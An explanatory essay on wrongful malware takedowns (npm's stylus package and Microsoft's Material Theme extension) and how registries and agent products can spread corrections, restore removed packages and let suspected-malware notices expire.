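On 23 July 2025, npm replaced stylus, a popular tool for styling web pages, with a placeholder that wrongly said the original contained malicious code. An account belonging to one of stylus's maintainers had published a different package that was malicious. npm then banned the account and treated every package associated with it as malware, according to Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage*. It's unclear whether a person or a program made this decision.

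Projects that depended on stylus stopped building. The maintainers publicized the problem on social media and worked with GitHub and npm to confirm that the package was clean. The disruption lasted about 12 hours, and GitHub has since marked its advisory as withdrawn.

Some companies had little or no trouble because they kept their own copies of npm packages. Their staff could examine stylus and decide to keep using it. Checkmarx also checked the package independently and made sure its malware database listed stylus as clean. Private copies can be dangerous when a warning is correct, because they may stay available after npm has removed the malware.

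Microsoft took much longer to correct its removal of Material Theme, the VS Code extension that it uninstalled from users' machines in February 2025. Outside researchers had said the extension contained malicious code, and Microsoft's own researchers said they had confirmed it. Microsoft also banned the developer, Mattia Astorino, and removed all of his other extensions. Together with the theme, they had more than 13 million installations.

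Two weeks later, Microsoft restored the account and the extensions. Its vice president Scott Hanselman apologised, writing "we moved fast and we messed up", according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*. He explained that the theme had set off several of Microsoft's malware detectors and that the investigation had then reached the wrong conclusion. Human review doesn't prevent every mistake, particularly when reviewers start with a list of alarms and code that is deliberately hard to read.

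The accusation had already spread by then. The day after the removal, the United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council issued an alert, *Malicious Code Found in VSCode Extensions* (2025), which repeated that researchers had found malicious code. Anyone who read only that alert would not have learned that Microsoft later changed its mind. Koi's original accusation, *A Wolf in Dark Mode*, is still online, and its full title calls the theme malicious, though a note added on 12 March says that the publisher has been restored.

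### Reaching everyone who received the wrong notice

A registry that withdraws a notice should send the correction to everyone who received the original, through the same channels. Marking the notice as withdrawn in a shared database is enough for software that regularly checks for changes, but it doesn't help people who copied the notice into a PDF or blog post. The registry therefore also needs to announce the correction publicly and contact the organisations it knows have repeated the notice.

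Agent products also have to reverse a mistaken removal. If they moved the skill to a separate folder instead of deleting it, they can offer to restore it and explain what happened. Otherwise, the user may have to find and install the skill again, and could easily pick a malicious copy.

Some recipients will still miss the correction. Registries could limit the damage by giving notices about *suspected* malware an expiry date. For example, if the registry that issued the notice hadn't confirmed the suspicion within a week, other registries and agent products would automatically stop blocking the skill. An attacker might benefit if the review took longer than that, so reviewers should be able to extend the deadline. Notices about confirmed malware shouldn't expire, because someone may still have an old copy years later.
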